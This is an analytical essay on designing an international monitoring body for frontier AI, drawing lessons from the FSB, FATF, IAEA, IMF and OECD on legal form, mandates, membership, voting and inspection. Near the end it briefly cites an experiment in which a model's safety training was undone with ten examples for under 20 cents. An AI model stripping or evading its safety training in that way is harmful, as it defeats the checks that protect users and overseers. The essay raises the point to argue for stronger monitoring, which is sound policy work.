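The 2012 Charter did not make the FSB a legal person, so it could not sign contracts or hold money in its own name. On 28 January 2013 its members made it an association under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, the legal form that Swiss sports clubs use. Its Articles of Association (current version in FSB, 2025) cover the budget, the audit and liability. The Charter still governs policy work, and Article 10 of the Articles repeats that decisions made under the Charter are not binding.

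The Articles protect members from their own organisation in several other ways. The association's decisions cannot override a member's legal framework. Members are not liable for its debts, and they can withdraw at any time. They can also recuse themselves from any activity that conflicts with their law or policy. Since a government can change its policy whenever it likes, this right to recuse is close to a right to opt out of anything.

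Legal personality and binding force are separate choices. The FSB has legal personality but no binding force. The Basel Committee has neither, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out.

### Why the members avoided a treaty

The FSB's members considered a treaty-based organisation but rejected it as not appropriate "at this juncture" in a report to the G20 leaders (FSB, 2012). They gave no reason in the same paragraph, but elsewhere in the report they asked for the FSB to remain "flexible, responsive, member-driven" and to keep senior officials working in "a collegial spirit of mutual trust".

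Two further reasons seem likely. Many members are central banks and market regulators rather than states, and such authorities generally cannot conclude treaties. A treaty would also have taken years, and the G20 wanted its reforms quickly.

Besides enforcement, the FSB's members gave up independent funding and legal immunities for the organization. The IAEA divides its administrative costs among its members and takes away the vote of any that falls two years behind. The FSB charges no membership fee, and in 2012 it chose to rely on the BIS for all its funding. The IAEA's Statute entitles it to the legal immunities (protection from lawsuits and official interference) it needs in every member country. The FSB relied on the BIS's agreement with the Swiss authorities for its immunities in Switzerland.

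They also gave up some protection against changes of government. *Multilateralism, Utopia and the Financial Stability Board* (2026), a speech by the FSB's Secretary General, denies that cooperation has collapsed but concedes that the consensus has changed, perhaps further or faster than before. A Secretary General would have an interest in sounding confident, so the concession is more informative than the denial. Under a treaty, governments could still have changed their minds, but their existing duties would have stayed in place until they formally left.

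The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, has warned that incomplete implementation of the G20's reforms leaves the financial system vulnerable to shocks, according to the FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* page. Incomplete implementation is to be expected when promises are unenforceable, but Basel standards are equally unenforceable and have been widely adopted, which suggests that legal force is not the whole explanation. Regulators adopt a rule partly because they helped to write it and want other countries' banks to meet it too.

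That motive is weaker when a body asks for information its holder would rather not share, so the FSB's legal form suits frontier AI less well than its popularity as a model suggests. A charter among national AI authorities could work only if each authority already had a right under national law to get evidence from developers. A treaty does not bind private companies directly either, but it can oblige states to pass laws that do.

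A designer could start with a charter and move to a treaty later. The FSB called its approach "gradual" and planned to reconsider its immunities after about five years. But it is still a Swiss association, and in September 2026 it repeated that its decisions are not binding (FSB 2026). Governments that accept a charter as a first step should expect to keep it for a long time, unless they write down which powers they will reconsider and when.

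### How mandates grow

The FATF at first dealt only with money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it also took on terrorist financing, which is a different problem because the money may be legal until somebody spends it on an attack.

The FATF did so in seven weeks. In a statement reproduced by the G7 Information Centre, the G7 finance ministers welcomed its decision to hold a special meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October to expand its mandate. The FATF published eight new recommendations on 31 October. According to International Information Programs (2001), a US government outlet, they included stricter identification of customers who send wire transfers and safeguards against the misuse of non-profit organisations. Members were to assess themselves by the end of December and comply fully by June 2002, and those that failed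 might face counter-measures. According to the OECD's *FATF Acts Against Terrorist Financing, Money Laundering and Non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2002), members had finished the first phase of this assessment by 1 February 2002.

A treaty body could not easily have matched this speed. The FATF could apply its existing staff, members and methods to the new subject at once, and its members did not have to ratify anything. Because it moved so quickly, a group of officials set rules affecting charities before most legislatures had debated them. Legislatures became involved later, when governments needed new laws to comply.

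The FATF's mandate also changed from fixed-term to open-ended. Its last fixed term was set to run from 2012 to 2020 (*Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, 2015), but its ministers made the mandate open-ended on 12 April 2019. FATF (2019) justified the change by calling the threats "enduring concerns". By then its work also covered the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

The FSB's members authorised it to develop standards after it had already begun doing so. Article 2(3) of the 2012 Charter lets the FSB develop standards itself where a regulatory gap threatens financial stability and no other standard-setting body covers the area, or where the issue cuts across several sectors. The 2009 Charter had no such clause, but the 2012 report to the G20 described this role as "in line with the current practice". The 2012 revision also added the task of monitoring whether members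 implement what they have agreed.

The Basel Committee's role changed even more. The press release that announced it, the BIS's *CB Governors of the Group-of-Ten countries and of Switzerland have established* (1975), gave the Committee's purpose as helping the governors with "surveillance and exchange of information". Its present Charter describes it as the primary global standard setter for the regulation of banks.

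The IAEA's work grew although its Statute hardly changed. According to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*, only three states had nuclear weapons when governments negotiated the text, and "nonproliferation" was not yet a policy term. But Article III allows the agency to apply safeguards to any arrangement between states if the parties ask. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty later used that provision to give the agency what became its best-known job. A drafter who expects the text to be nearly impossible to amend should include similar provisions so that willing states can add duties by separate agreement.

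### A narrow mandate or a broad one

Governments accept a narrow mandate more readily because they can see what they are agreeing to. A narrow mandate also makes failure easier to see. If a body's only task is to test whether frontier models can help someone make a biological weapon, everyone will know whether it has done the tests. But the next danger may be something else, and the same body would have no authority to examine a model that could break into computer networks.

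A mandate to "assess the risks of AI" covers both cases, but it also covers unemployment, copyright and election advertising. Members would then argue over the work programme, and the staff could spend years on other topics without examining any dangerous models. The Financial Stability Forum's general mandate had a similar defect.

Broad mandates also give members grounds for later disputes. Under its Statute, the IAEA must both spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and ensure that its help serves no military purpose. In July 2026 Iran's Foreign Ministry (2026) complained of the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards", which it said absorbed most of the regular budget and left technical cooperation dependent on voluntary contributions. Iran is not a neutral critic, since the Board had made a finding against it a year earlier. But it could quote Article II of the Statute in support, and developing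 countries that have no dispute with the inspectors may well share the complaint about funding.

How broad a mandate should be depends on how hard it is to amend. If members can change it at their next meeting, they can start with a short list of tasks and add to it, as the FATF did. A narrow list in a treaty may outlast the problem it was written for by decades, so a treaty has to cover a wider subject from the start.

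The mandate also needs to define the range of risks the body covers separately from its powers. A mandate for frontier AI could let the body watch for any severe harm from the most capable models, including harms nobody has listed, but let it demand information only about specified kinds of test results and incidents. Developers and their governments have much more reason to resist an open-ended power to demand information than a broad remit to study risks, so limiting only the body's powers seems better than limiting both.

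### Drafting faults and how they show

The most common fault in a mandate is a task without the power to perform it. For example, the Basel Committee was meant to build an early warning system, but no member had to report a weak bank, and the committee never built it. Signs of this fault are an item that returns to every agenda, or repeated public appeals to members to do what they promised. A drafter can check for it by writing, next to each task, the clause that provides the means to perform it. For the FSB's task of monitoring implementation, that clause is Article 6, in which members agree to take part. For its task of assessing vulnerabilities, the Charter provides a committee but does not require anyone to supply the data.

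Overlap with other bodies is harder to see in a single document. The FSB and the Basel Committee both have a clause about filling regulatory gaps that pose risks to financial stability. The FSB's clause covers areas outside any other standard-setter's domain, but it also covers "issues that have cross-sectoral implications", as most serious risks do, so it doesn't settle which body should act first. If banks held large amounts of a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value against a currency, the Basel Committee would be responsible for the banks' holdings, but the token market crosses sectors. Either body could act or wait for the other, which could produce duplicate standards or none. The FSB's Charter partly deals with this by making the FSB responsible for clarifying such boundaries and by having the standard-setters report to it. A new AI body would have no comparable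 position over the UN panel or the national AI safety institutes unless its founders negotiated one.

The FSB's Charter also sets no date for reviewing the mandate. It requires periodic reviews of who is eligible for membership, how many seats each jurisdiction has and who sits on the Steering Committee, but not of whether the ten tasks are still the right ones. The catch-all task lets the FSB take on new work, so in 2026 the Secretary General could list stablecoins and AI among its priorities without an amendment to the Charter. The lack of a mandate review is more likely to let old work continue after it should have stopped than to keep new work out.

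An expiry date would force a review, as the FATF's fixed terms did. It would also let a few members close the body by refusing to renew it, a serious danger if decisions require consensus. In a speech to ministers, the FATF's leadership argued for an open-ended mandate with ministerial meetings every four years (FATF). The ministers agreed to meet every two years from 2022, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FATF releases permanent mandate to combat money laundering and other proliferation financing* (2019).

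The IAEA's Statute put the question of a general review on the agenda of the fifth annual conference after the treaty took effect, and the agency would continue regardless of what the members decided. Five years is too long for frontier AI, given how often developers replace their models. A review every two years would be better, with the old mandate continuing if members cannot agree on a new one.

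## Choosing members and voting rules

A mandate to collect information is of little use if the governments that could supply it don't join. Founders can invite only the states that matter most for the risk, or admit any state that wants to join. This choice affects how much members will share with one another and who will accept the body's findings.

### A small club or every state

Members of a small club can act quickly and speak frankly. A supervisor who suspects that a large bank at home is in trouble might tell ten colleagues in a closed meeting, but would be foolish to tell 190 delegations, because one leak could start a run on the bank. A small club can also cover most of a risk if the risk is concentrated in a few countries. According to the report that contains Helleiner's chapter, defenders of the FSB's limited membership argue that its member countries have most of the financial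 markets and will have to carry out most of the reforms.

The report replies that developing countries outside the FSB are more vulnerable when regulation fails. They are also affected by standards they did not help write, and Helleiner notes that the FSB openly admits these standards can have unintended consequences for non-members. The chapter quotes Paul Martin, Canada's finance minister in 1999, who thought it unreasonable to expect governments to follow rules "'forced' on them by a process in which they did not participate". A club also leaves gaps in coverage, since a firm can move risky business to a country whose regulator is not a member.

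A body that exchanges early warnings can stay small for longer than one that sets common standards. Warnings depend on candour, and a few well-informed members can exchange them without anyone else's consent. Standards work only if non-members adopt them too, as most did with the Basel Committee's 8% capital rule.

### Seats at the FSB

In March 2026 the FSB had 70 member institutions: 57 authorities from 24 jurisdictions, three EU bodies, and ten international institutions and standard-setting bodies such as the IMF and the Basel Committee. All of them sit in the Plenary, which makes every decision under the Charter.

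According to the Charter, a jurisdiction's number of seats reflects the size of its economy, its financial market activity and how it organises financial oversight. The G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and Russia have three seats each, usually for the finance ministry, the central bank and a regulator. Eleven others have two, and Hong Kong and Singapore have one. Five of the eleven (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey) had one seat until a review by the FSB (2014) gave them a second to strengthen the voice of emerging economies.

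The Plenary decides by consensus "without voting", so an additional seat does not bring an additional vote. The extra seat lets another authority from the same country hear and join the discussion, which members evidently care about. According to the FSB's procedural guidelines (FSB, 2021), France, Germany and Italy had to take turns giving up one of their seats when the European Central Bank gained a second seat in 2016. The displaced official sits at the back of the room, with full rights to speak.

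Six regional groups connect the FSB with about 70 other jurisdictions. An FSB member and a non-member co-chair each group. Since 2014, the non-member co-chairs have had a standing invitation to Plenary meetings, and they receive the same papers as the other participants. The rest of the group relies on the papers the secretariat sends within 14 days after the meeting, and any member can object to the release of a paper.

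These groups let non-members give their views, but the members still decide. Helleiner suggests that the FSB should have to respond to the groups' recommendations and should make their non-member chairs full members of the Plenary. In the longer term, Helleiner favours near-universal membership, with constituencies like the IMF's, where one representative can speak for several countries, to keep meetings to a manageable size. Most of the countries that would share a representative currently have none, though someone representing a dozen countries that disagree may not have much to say.

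### Seats at the IAEA

The IAEA combines universal membership with a small governing board. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference approves the budget and the appointment of the Director General, and elects part of the 35-seat Board of Governors, which runs the agency between conferences.

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, members join the Board by designation or election. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members whose nuclear technology is "most advanced", and a country's output of raw materials such as uranium counts towards this. It also designates the most advanced member from each of the eight world regions not represented among the ten, which in practice brings the total to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Twenty of these seats have fixed regional quotas, from five for Latin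 America to one for the Far East, and two rotate among neighbouring regions. Elected members must stand down after their term, but designated members can stay for as long as they keep their technical rank. The eleven states elected in September 2025 included Belgium, Saudi Arabia and Togo (IAEA, 2025).

Governments have argued about this formula since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute through the agency's archives. In the 1956 negotiations, Belgium, then a major source of uranium, argued that the producers, "without whom there would be no Agency", were entitled to a seat. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation". Egypt wanted countries that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it.

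African states had the strongest complaint. In 1961 the General Conference voted to enlarge the Board to give Africa and the Middle East more seats, but at the same session it failed to elect the African candidate. It elected no African state the next year either. Ghana and Tunisia could attend without a vote, which some Board members called "second-class membership". By 1977 Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members (23%) but only 15% of the Board's seats.

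The industrial countries replied that a larger Board would work less well. In the 1980s the United States circulated a paper arguing that a 44-member Board would find it harder to reach consensus and might turn from an executive body into a legislative one. The point is fair, but the United States had a secure seat. The Board still has 35 members, and the enlargement that the Conference approved in 1999 is not in force. Mayhew also counts twelve member states that belong to no regional group and so cannot join the Board.

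Because the Statute reserves seats for the "most advanced" members without naming them, the Board can designate a rising nuclear power without a new treaty, as long as a place is free. In 1984, members had to amend the Statute to make room for China. A drafter could use a similar criterion, but would do better to put regional quotas outside the treaty, in rules that the full membership can change by a two-thirds vote.

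### Who speaks for a member

The FSB's Charter requires members to send central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers, or in some cases their deputies. Regulators can change what bank inspectors look for within a month, but they usually cannot promise a new law. Ministers can, although they have to defend the government's position and may lose office at the next election. The FSB gets some of the advantages of each by seating up to three authorities from one country.

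Most governors on the IAEA Board are ambassadors. Rauf (2024), in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, complains of "rampant politicization, factionalism and lack of technical focus". Appointing more physicists might improve the discussion of inspection methods, but it would probably not settle the disputes over Iran and North Korea, where governments disagree about what to do as well as about the facts.

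Expert bodies appoint individuals who serve in a personal capacity, giving their own judgement and taking no instructions from a government. The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve on these terms. Such a group can publish a conclusion that a government dislikes, and the government can truthfully say that it never agreed. But the experts cannot commit a state to act on the conclusion or order a company to hand over its test results.

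Independence also depends on who selects the experts and who pays them. In its handbook for reviews of individual countries, the FSB (2017) says that the three to five experts on a review team should not prejudge the result on the basis of their own institutions' policies. But those institutions nominate the experts, pay their costs and employ them afterwards, so an expert from a central bank might hesitate to criticise a practice that the bank also follows.

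A sensible division for frontier AI would have independent experts write the technical findings and officials decide how to respond. Each jurisdiction could follow the FSB and send two officials, one from the institute that tests models and one from the authority with legal power over developers. If only officials from the testing institutes attended, no one present could promise to obtain missing evidence from a company.

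### When the member under review can block

Under consensus, governments are more likely to carry out decisions because they accepted them, and a country where developers are based will join more readily because the others cannot outvote it. But if a body needs every member's agreement to publish a finding, the member it criticises can block publication. It can also threaten to do so unless the wording is softened, and outsiders will see only the softer version.

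| Body | Rule | Can the member under review block? |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian commission for the New START treaty | Consensus of the two parties | Yes |
| FSB Plenary, on peer reviews | Consensus, which a clear majority can satisfy | No |
| OECD Working Group on Bribery, on monitoring reports | "Consensus minus one" | No |
| IAEA Board | Simple majority; two-thirds for the budget | No |

The New START commission was the place to resolve complaints that a country had broken the treaty, but it could not meet without the accused country. Wasil and colleagues report that in January 2023 the US State Department accused Russia of breaking the treaty, partly because Russia had not met in the commission since October 2021.

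At the OECD, governments review each other's enforcement of a treaty against bribing foreign officials. The reviews are compulsory for every party, and the OECD publishes all the reports. Governments adopt the reports by "consensus minus one", as the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* explains, so the country under evaluation cannot veto the findings. Any other government still can, so two friendly governments could protect each other by each objecting to reports on the other.

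Under the FSB's handbook, consensus is "not synonymous with unanimity", and no single jurisdiction can block a peer review report that a clear majority supports. The reviewed country may add its own view to the report. But since the Plenary does not vote, someone, presumably the chair, has to judge when a majority is clear. The reviewed country also has influence earlier, because the secretariat consults it "to agree on the scope" of the review. The committee in charge makes the final choice of topics, but a country that persuades the secretariat to drop an awkward topic could keep it out of the report without needing a veto.

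Smaller authorities can lose influence under consensus even when no one overrules them. The FSB often circulates a paper for written comments, normally for at least eight weekdays, and assumes that members who don't reply have no comment. A large central bank can assign a specialist to each paper, but an authority with a staff of three may fail to comment on an important one.

A body can use different voting rules for different decisions. Members could adopt findings about a member without its consent, but require consensus for any new duty. The IAEA's two-thirds majority seems right for the budget, since it prevents one dissatisfied member from shutting the body down.

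The founding instrument should also set out what happens when the other members cannot accept a member's conduct. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, three organisations have handled its membership differently. The Russian authorities have agreed not to attend FSB meetings but remain listed as members. Russia has kept its designated seat at the IAEA. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (EEAS, 2026), the EU called the conduct of a designated member "unacceptable" but acknowledged that the Statute bases designation on nuclear technology. The OECD suspended Russia from the bribery group in April 2022, except for monitoring under the treaty. The OECD's approach is the best for a monitoring body because the suspended state loses its say over others but is still examined itself.

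### Who should found a body for frontier AI

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a body with both countries as members could in principle monitor nearly all frontier development. This is an argument for starting with those two countries, which could agree on something narrow, such as telling each other about serious incidents, without waiting for many other governments. OpenAI has proposed a body that would include China.

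None of the rules for overriding a veto would work if the United States and China were the only members. Under consensus minus one, either government could approve a report on the other's developers by itself. Neither would accept that, so each would keep a veto over findings about its own companies, and other countries would have to rely on what the two rivals chose to tell them.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers to build on cooperation among allies. An International AI Agency would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. The paper lists the network's members as the EU's AI Office and ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. These governments find it easier to share sensitive security information with one another than with China, and their institutes do similar work. An agreement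 to share American test results with Britain and Japan could start before governments had decided what to share with China.

A body founded without China could not monitor Chinese developers, and China might not want to join later under rules it had no part in writing. Belfield proposes letting only states with certified regulation import the most advanced AI chips, which would give most states a good reason to join. But a Chinese official could easily see this condition as an extension of American export controls, which the plan does build on.

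Starting with allies still looks better for the first few years, mainly because the problem to solve is that information goes unshared, and allies are more likely to be candid. The United States must be among them, since no other ally has comparable authority over American developers. The founders should publish the criteria for joining and promise to reopen the early rules when a state with major developers joins. They should not call the body global until it is. Washington and Beijing could exchange a limited set of incident reports alongside the body's work.

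States without frontier AI developers have a claim to membership because they bear some of the risk, and some of them also control things that developers need. In 1977 Niger said it would be "absurd" if the regions with the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard on the IAEA Board. The Netherlands could make a similar argument today, since a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Belfield finds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas goods under nuclear export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

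A board modeled on the IAEA's could reserve some seats for states with frontier developers and let the full membership elect the rest. Wasil and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the agreements they studied. Founders would then face Egypt's question about proof, because there is no agreed measure of which states are most advanced in AI. They could count the models that each country's developers have trained with more than a set amount of computing. Governments have used 10^26 operations as a threshold for extra scrutiny, but the board would have to revise that figure as training methods improve.

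The exact split of seats probably matters less than the argument over it suggests. An elected majority could approve an unwelcome finding about an American company, but it could not make the American government supply evidence for the next finding. Elected seats would still be worth having because they would give other states access to the findings and a say in which risks to examine.

### Companies as members, observers or neither

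Developers could argue for seats as Belgium did in 1956, on the grounds that without them there would be nothing to monitor. They also know which tests are practical. Belfield estimates that international governance needs to cover five to ten developers, which is few enough for each to have a seat.

Making AI developers members would nevertheless be a mistake. A company would help decide what the body says about its own model, and under a strict consensus rule it could block the finding. It would also see confidential safety results from its competitors. Observer status avoids the veto, but a developer that sits through every meeting still learns which dangers worry the examiners and how they plan to test for them, and it can prepare its next model accordingly.

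The FSB admits no private firms as members, but its chair may invite their representatives to specific sessions of the Plenary after consulting the members. Helleiner objects that the Charter names the private sector but no other group in society, so banks can expect access that consumer organisations cannot. Such access raises concerns about capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Many scholars and journalists have suspected that capture contributed to lax regulation before the 2007–08 crisis, though Helleiner describes this as speculation.

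In 2012 the FSB's members added a promise of public consultation to its Charter. In the year to March 2026 the FSB held only one consultation, which drew nine public responses, while its secretariat hosted 14 events for more than 170 people from industry and universities. Groups that cannot afford staff to follow technical policy may gain little from a right to comment on it.

An AI body could invite developers to technical sessions and ask them to leave before members discuss findings. It should invite independent safety researchers and civil society groups on the same terms and pay their travel costs. Helleiner also recommends publishing agendas, minutes and attendance lists, which would let outsiders see whose advice the members had heard.

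Companies that are excluded from membership can still have influence, because a government may argue for its own developers. They could also gain influence through funding. The BIS provided 14.9 million of the 15.2 million Swiss francs of staff and other direct costs that the FSB recorded in the year to March 2026, and Helleiner asks whether an organisation should depend so heavily on one of its members. A monitoring body that relied on voluntary contributions from developers would be in a much worse position. If developers are to pay for it, governments should collect the money as a compulsory levy, so that no company can threaten to withhold its share after an unfavourable report.

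## Getting the information

Governments can join and fund a monitoring body but still tell it very little. The most important evidence usually belongs to someone with a reason to withhold it, so what the body learns depends on whether they may refuse to share it and on who chooses the documents.

### Six means of access, from weak to strong

| Means of access | Example | What the holder can still do |
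|---|---|---|
| Public sources | IPCC reviews of published research | Publish nothing |
| Voluntary reports | Biological Weapons Convention | Leave out anything awkward |
| Peer review | FSB | Answer selectively |
| Compulsory consultation | IMF | Supply poor figures, or none on single companies |
| Standing data collection | Banks' regular returns to supervisors | Misreport until someone checks |
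| Inspection | IAEA | Use a place nobody inspects, or refuse entry and break the agreement |

The ranking is a rough guide to how hard it is to hide a fact from the body. Before 1991 the IAEA had a right to special inspections but hardly dared to use it, and good monthly figures would have been more useful. Public sources can also be more useful than they seem. When a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, a body can test it without asking the developer.

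Inspections can be continuous or periodic. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under the START I treaty, each country's inspectors stayed at some of the other's facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a missile or other item the treaty covered. The later New START treaty relied instead on periodic visits and data exchanges, possibly because a permanent presence was expensive.

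### What financial bodies can ask of governments

The FSB began its peer reviews in 2010, and every member must undergo them. A thematic review compares all the members on one subject. According to the FSB's *Peer Reviews*, the subject can be one that no international standard covers yet. That would be useful for AI. A country review examines one member and mainly follows up the recommendations of an earlier assessment by the IMF and the World Bank, according to the *Financial Stability Board Handbook for Peer Reviews*.

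The authorities under review answer a questionnaire, and the review team compares their answers with published material and asks further questions. In Hong Kong, for example, the reviewers looked at the rules for closing a failing financial firm. According to the financial news service Mondo Visione, they recommended that the authorities adopt the missing rules, plan how they would close particular firms and get the funding arrangements working. Peer review is good at finding missing laws, because other regulators know what to look for, but much worse at finding a bank that hides its losses, because the reviewers do not see the bank's books.

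The IMF has a stronger right to information, because Article IV of its founding treaty obliges members to provide what it needs for its regular consultations. But under Article VIII, members need not supply information so detailed that it discloses the affairs of individuals or corporations. The IMF can work within this limit because it mostly studies whole economies. Nearly everything a body for frontier AI would need to know concerns the affairs of a few corporations, so copying the IMF's wording would give it a right to very little of that information.

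Figures can be false even when there is a duty to provide them. From 2007, Argentina's government interfered with the office that calculated inflation. The official rate for 2012 was about 10%, while private economists estimated roughly 25%. The IMF's Executive Board did not censure Argentina until February 2013, and Argentina completed no Article IV consultation between 2006 and 2016. Outsiders could see the problem because anyone can check prices in a shop, but few people outside an AI developer could check its internal test results.

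The IMF and the World Bank also run the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which they started in 1999. A team spends months assessing one country's financial system. It checks supervision against international standards, reviews the arrangements for handling a crisis and runs stress tests, which estimate the losses banks would suffer in events such as a deep recession. Participation was voluntary for every country until 2010, when the IMF made the stability part compulsory every five years for 25 jurisdictions with large or closely connected financial sectors. It later added more jurisdictions.

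These assessments examine the condition of banks more closely than an Article IV consultation does, but national law sometimes bars supervisors from showing IMF staff confidential data on individual banks. The staff then have to run their stress tests on published accounts or let the supervisors run the tests for them. A designer should therefore check whether national secrecy laws allow members to hand over the information they promised in the founding instrument.

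### A mandate without data

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists non-bank finance among the six areas of reform that it monitors most closely. Non-banks include hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and money market funds, and they hold about half of the world's financial assets. The FSB publishes yearly totals for the sector, but these do not show who has borrowed from whom, or who would have to sell if prices fell.

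Before Archegos Capital Management collapsed in March 2021, no regulator had details of all its contracts with banks. Archegos invested one family's money and used these contracts to make very large bets on a few shares. Each bank knew little about the other banks' contracts, and Archegos did not have to publish its positions. A regulator who had added up the contracts a month before the shares fell would have seen the danger. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

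Since 2013 the BIS has run a data hub that collects confidential figures on the largest banks' exposures and funding from their home supervisors, who can demand the figures under national law. Many non-banks have no supervisor with a comparable power. Supervisors that do have it may not be allowed to share the data abroad. Countries also define basic terms such as leverage (borrowing to enlarge a bet) differently.

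In 2025, the FSB set up a Nonbank Data Task Force to work on these gaps, with leveraged trading in government bond markets as a test case. Starting with one market seems sensible, but hedge funds will have to report more only if FSB members change their own rules. The FSB has had a duty to watch for systemic risk since its founding in 2009, and it is still working out how to monitor nonbanks, where much of that risk now lies.

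### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA can check what states tell it, at least about nuclear material. Each state first declares the design of its plants and the material in them. The IAEA then divides each plant into areas small enough for inspectors to measure what enters and leaves.

Material accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

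Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The difference is rarely zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste.

In a large plant, these errors can hide the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year, an uncertainty of 1% amounts to 80 kg. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that the books of its Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kg short after 25 years, about 3% of the plutonium involved. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste and to overestimates of the plutonium in the incoming fuel. Nobody has shown that any of it was taken, but accounting alone could not have proved that none was.

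If seals and cameras show that nobody has opened a store since inspectors last measured it, they can rely on that measurement instead of repeating it. During an inspection, they count items, weigh some of them, take radiation readings and send small samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna. They choose many of the items they check at random so that the operator cannot prepare only those items.

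In the last step, evaluation, analysts at headquarters combine the inspection results with satellite images, trade records and scientific publications, and look for inconsistencies. Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state.

The IAEA decides how closely to inspect using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. Each material also has a detection time, which is how soon inspectors aim to notice that a significant quantity is missing.

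| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

For example, if Iran's entire 440.9 kg stock before the attacks had been enriched to 60%, it would have contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

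Neither number is very cautious. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into the metal parts of a weapon in seven to ten days, so a state that took the metal just after a monthly visit could finish those parts before the next one. More frequent visits would cost more and annoy states that have nothing to hide. Still, a published numerical goal lets outsiders argue about whether the number is right, which they could not do with an instruction to "monitor adequately".

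All of this concerns material that the state has declared. To look for undeclared material, inspectors need the fuller reports and wider access that the Additional Protocol provides. The reports cover everything from uranium mines to waste, and inspectors can normally visit a place at 24 hours' notice, or a building at two hours' notice if they are already on the site for another inspection. If a state has no protocol in force, the IAEA will usually say only that its declared material stayed in peaceful use. A protocol allows the agency to say the same of all the state's nuclear material after a longer evaluation, and inspectors may then visit less often.

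### How many sites to inspect

No inspectorate can visit everything, but random inspections can deter cheating if the chance of discovery is high enough. Suppose there are N sites, d of them are in breach, and inspectors visit n sites at random. The chance of visiting at least one site in breach is

1 − C(N−d, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every site visited is innocent, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of finding a breach.

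Inspecting a random sample of sites works well for catching widespread cheating but poorly for catching a single cheat. If five of 100 sites are in breach, 20 inspections have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of them, and 45 have just over a 95% chance. If only one site is in breach, the chance of finding it equals the share of sites visited, so 20 inspections give a 20% chance and a 95% chance requires 95 inspections.

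The formula assumes that an inspector who visits a site in breach always notices. If inspectors notice only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 68% to about 41% with 20 visits, and from 95% to about 72% with 45. This matters a lot for AI because an inspector looking at a computer cluster may be unable to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one. Training inspectors better may then help more than adding visits.

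It also assumes that inspectors choose sites at random, that sites cannot clean up between the notice and the visit, and that the list of sites is complete. The last assumption is the weakest. Visiting the 100 declared sites, however often, will not reveal a breach at an undeclared one, which is why the IAEA needs the Additional Protocol as well as inspections.

With ten frontier developers, inspectors have little reason to visit only a sample. They could afford to visit all ten, and if one were in breach, visiting five would give them a 50% chance of missing it. Sampling makes more sense inside each company, where inspectors could pick a few dozen training runs, test results or incident reports out of thousands and check them against the original records.

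### What a body could count for frontier AI

Of the inputs to AI, chips are the most like uranium because they are physical objects with serial numbers, and very few companies make the best ones. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that several treat advanced chips much as the nuclear system treats weapons material. A common objection in the same literature is that AI itself is digital and hard to detect. Both points are true, and together they suggest monitoring AI by counting chips, since nobody can count the software directly.

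A chip register would miss some chips from the start. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least 160 million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around 30,000 dollars each, that would be a little over 5,000 chips, far fewer than the largest data centres hold, but other networks may have gone undetected. A register would work best for very large stocks, which are hard to hide and which frontier training needs.

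Computing use is a better guide to what developers do with the chips. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and spend 40% of that capacity on useful work, they perform about 6 × 10^25 useful operations in 90 days. That is six times the 10^25 threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Inspectors could compare a developer's declared computing use with its chip count and electricity bills, much as the IAEA compares a plant's records with its stock of nuclear material.

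Such totals miss small but dangerous changes. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Gomes prefers chips that record what they run and sign the record, so an outsider can check it later. If this worked at scale, it would be the closest equivalent to an IAEA seal. But the chips already in use were not built for it, so a body that starts soon will have to rely mostly on developers' own logs.

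Evaluation results, which show what a model can do in tests, are closest to the risk itself. But a developer can choose which results to report, so a body would need the raw answers as well as the summary. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the developer had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, though it still agreed, because of other evidence, that the risk was very low. The miscount may well have been an honest mistake, but someone reading only the summary could not have found it.

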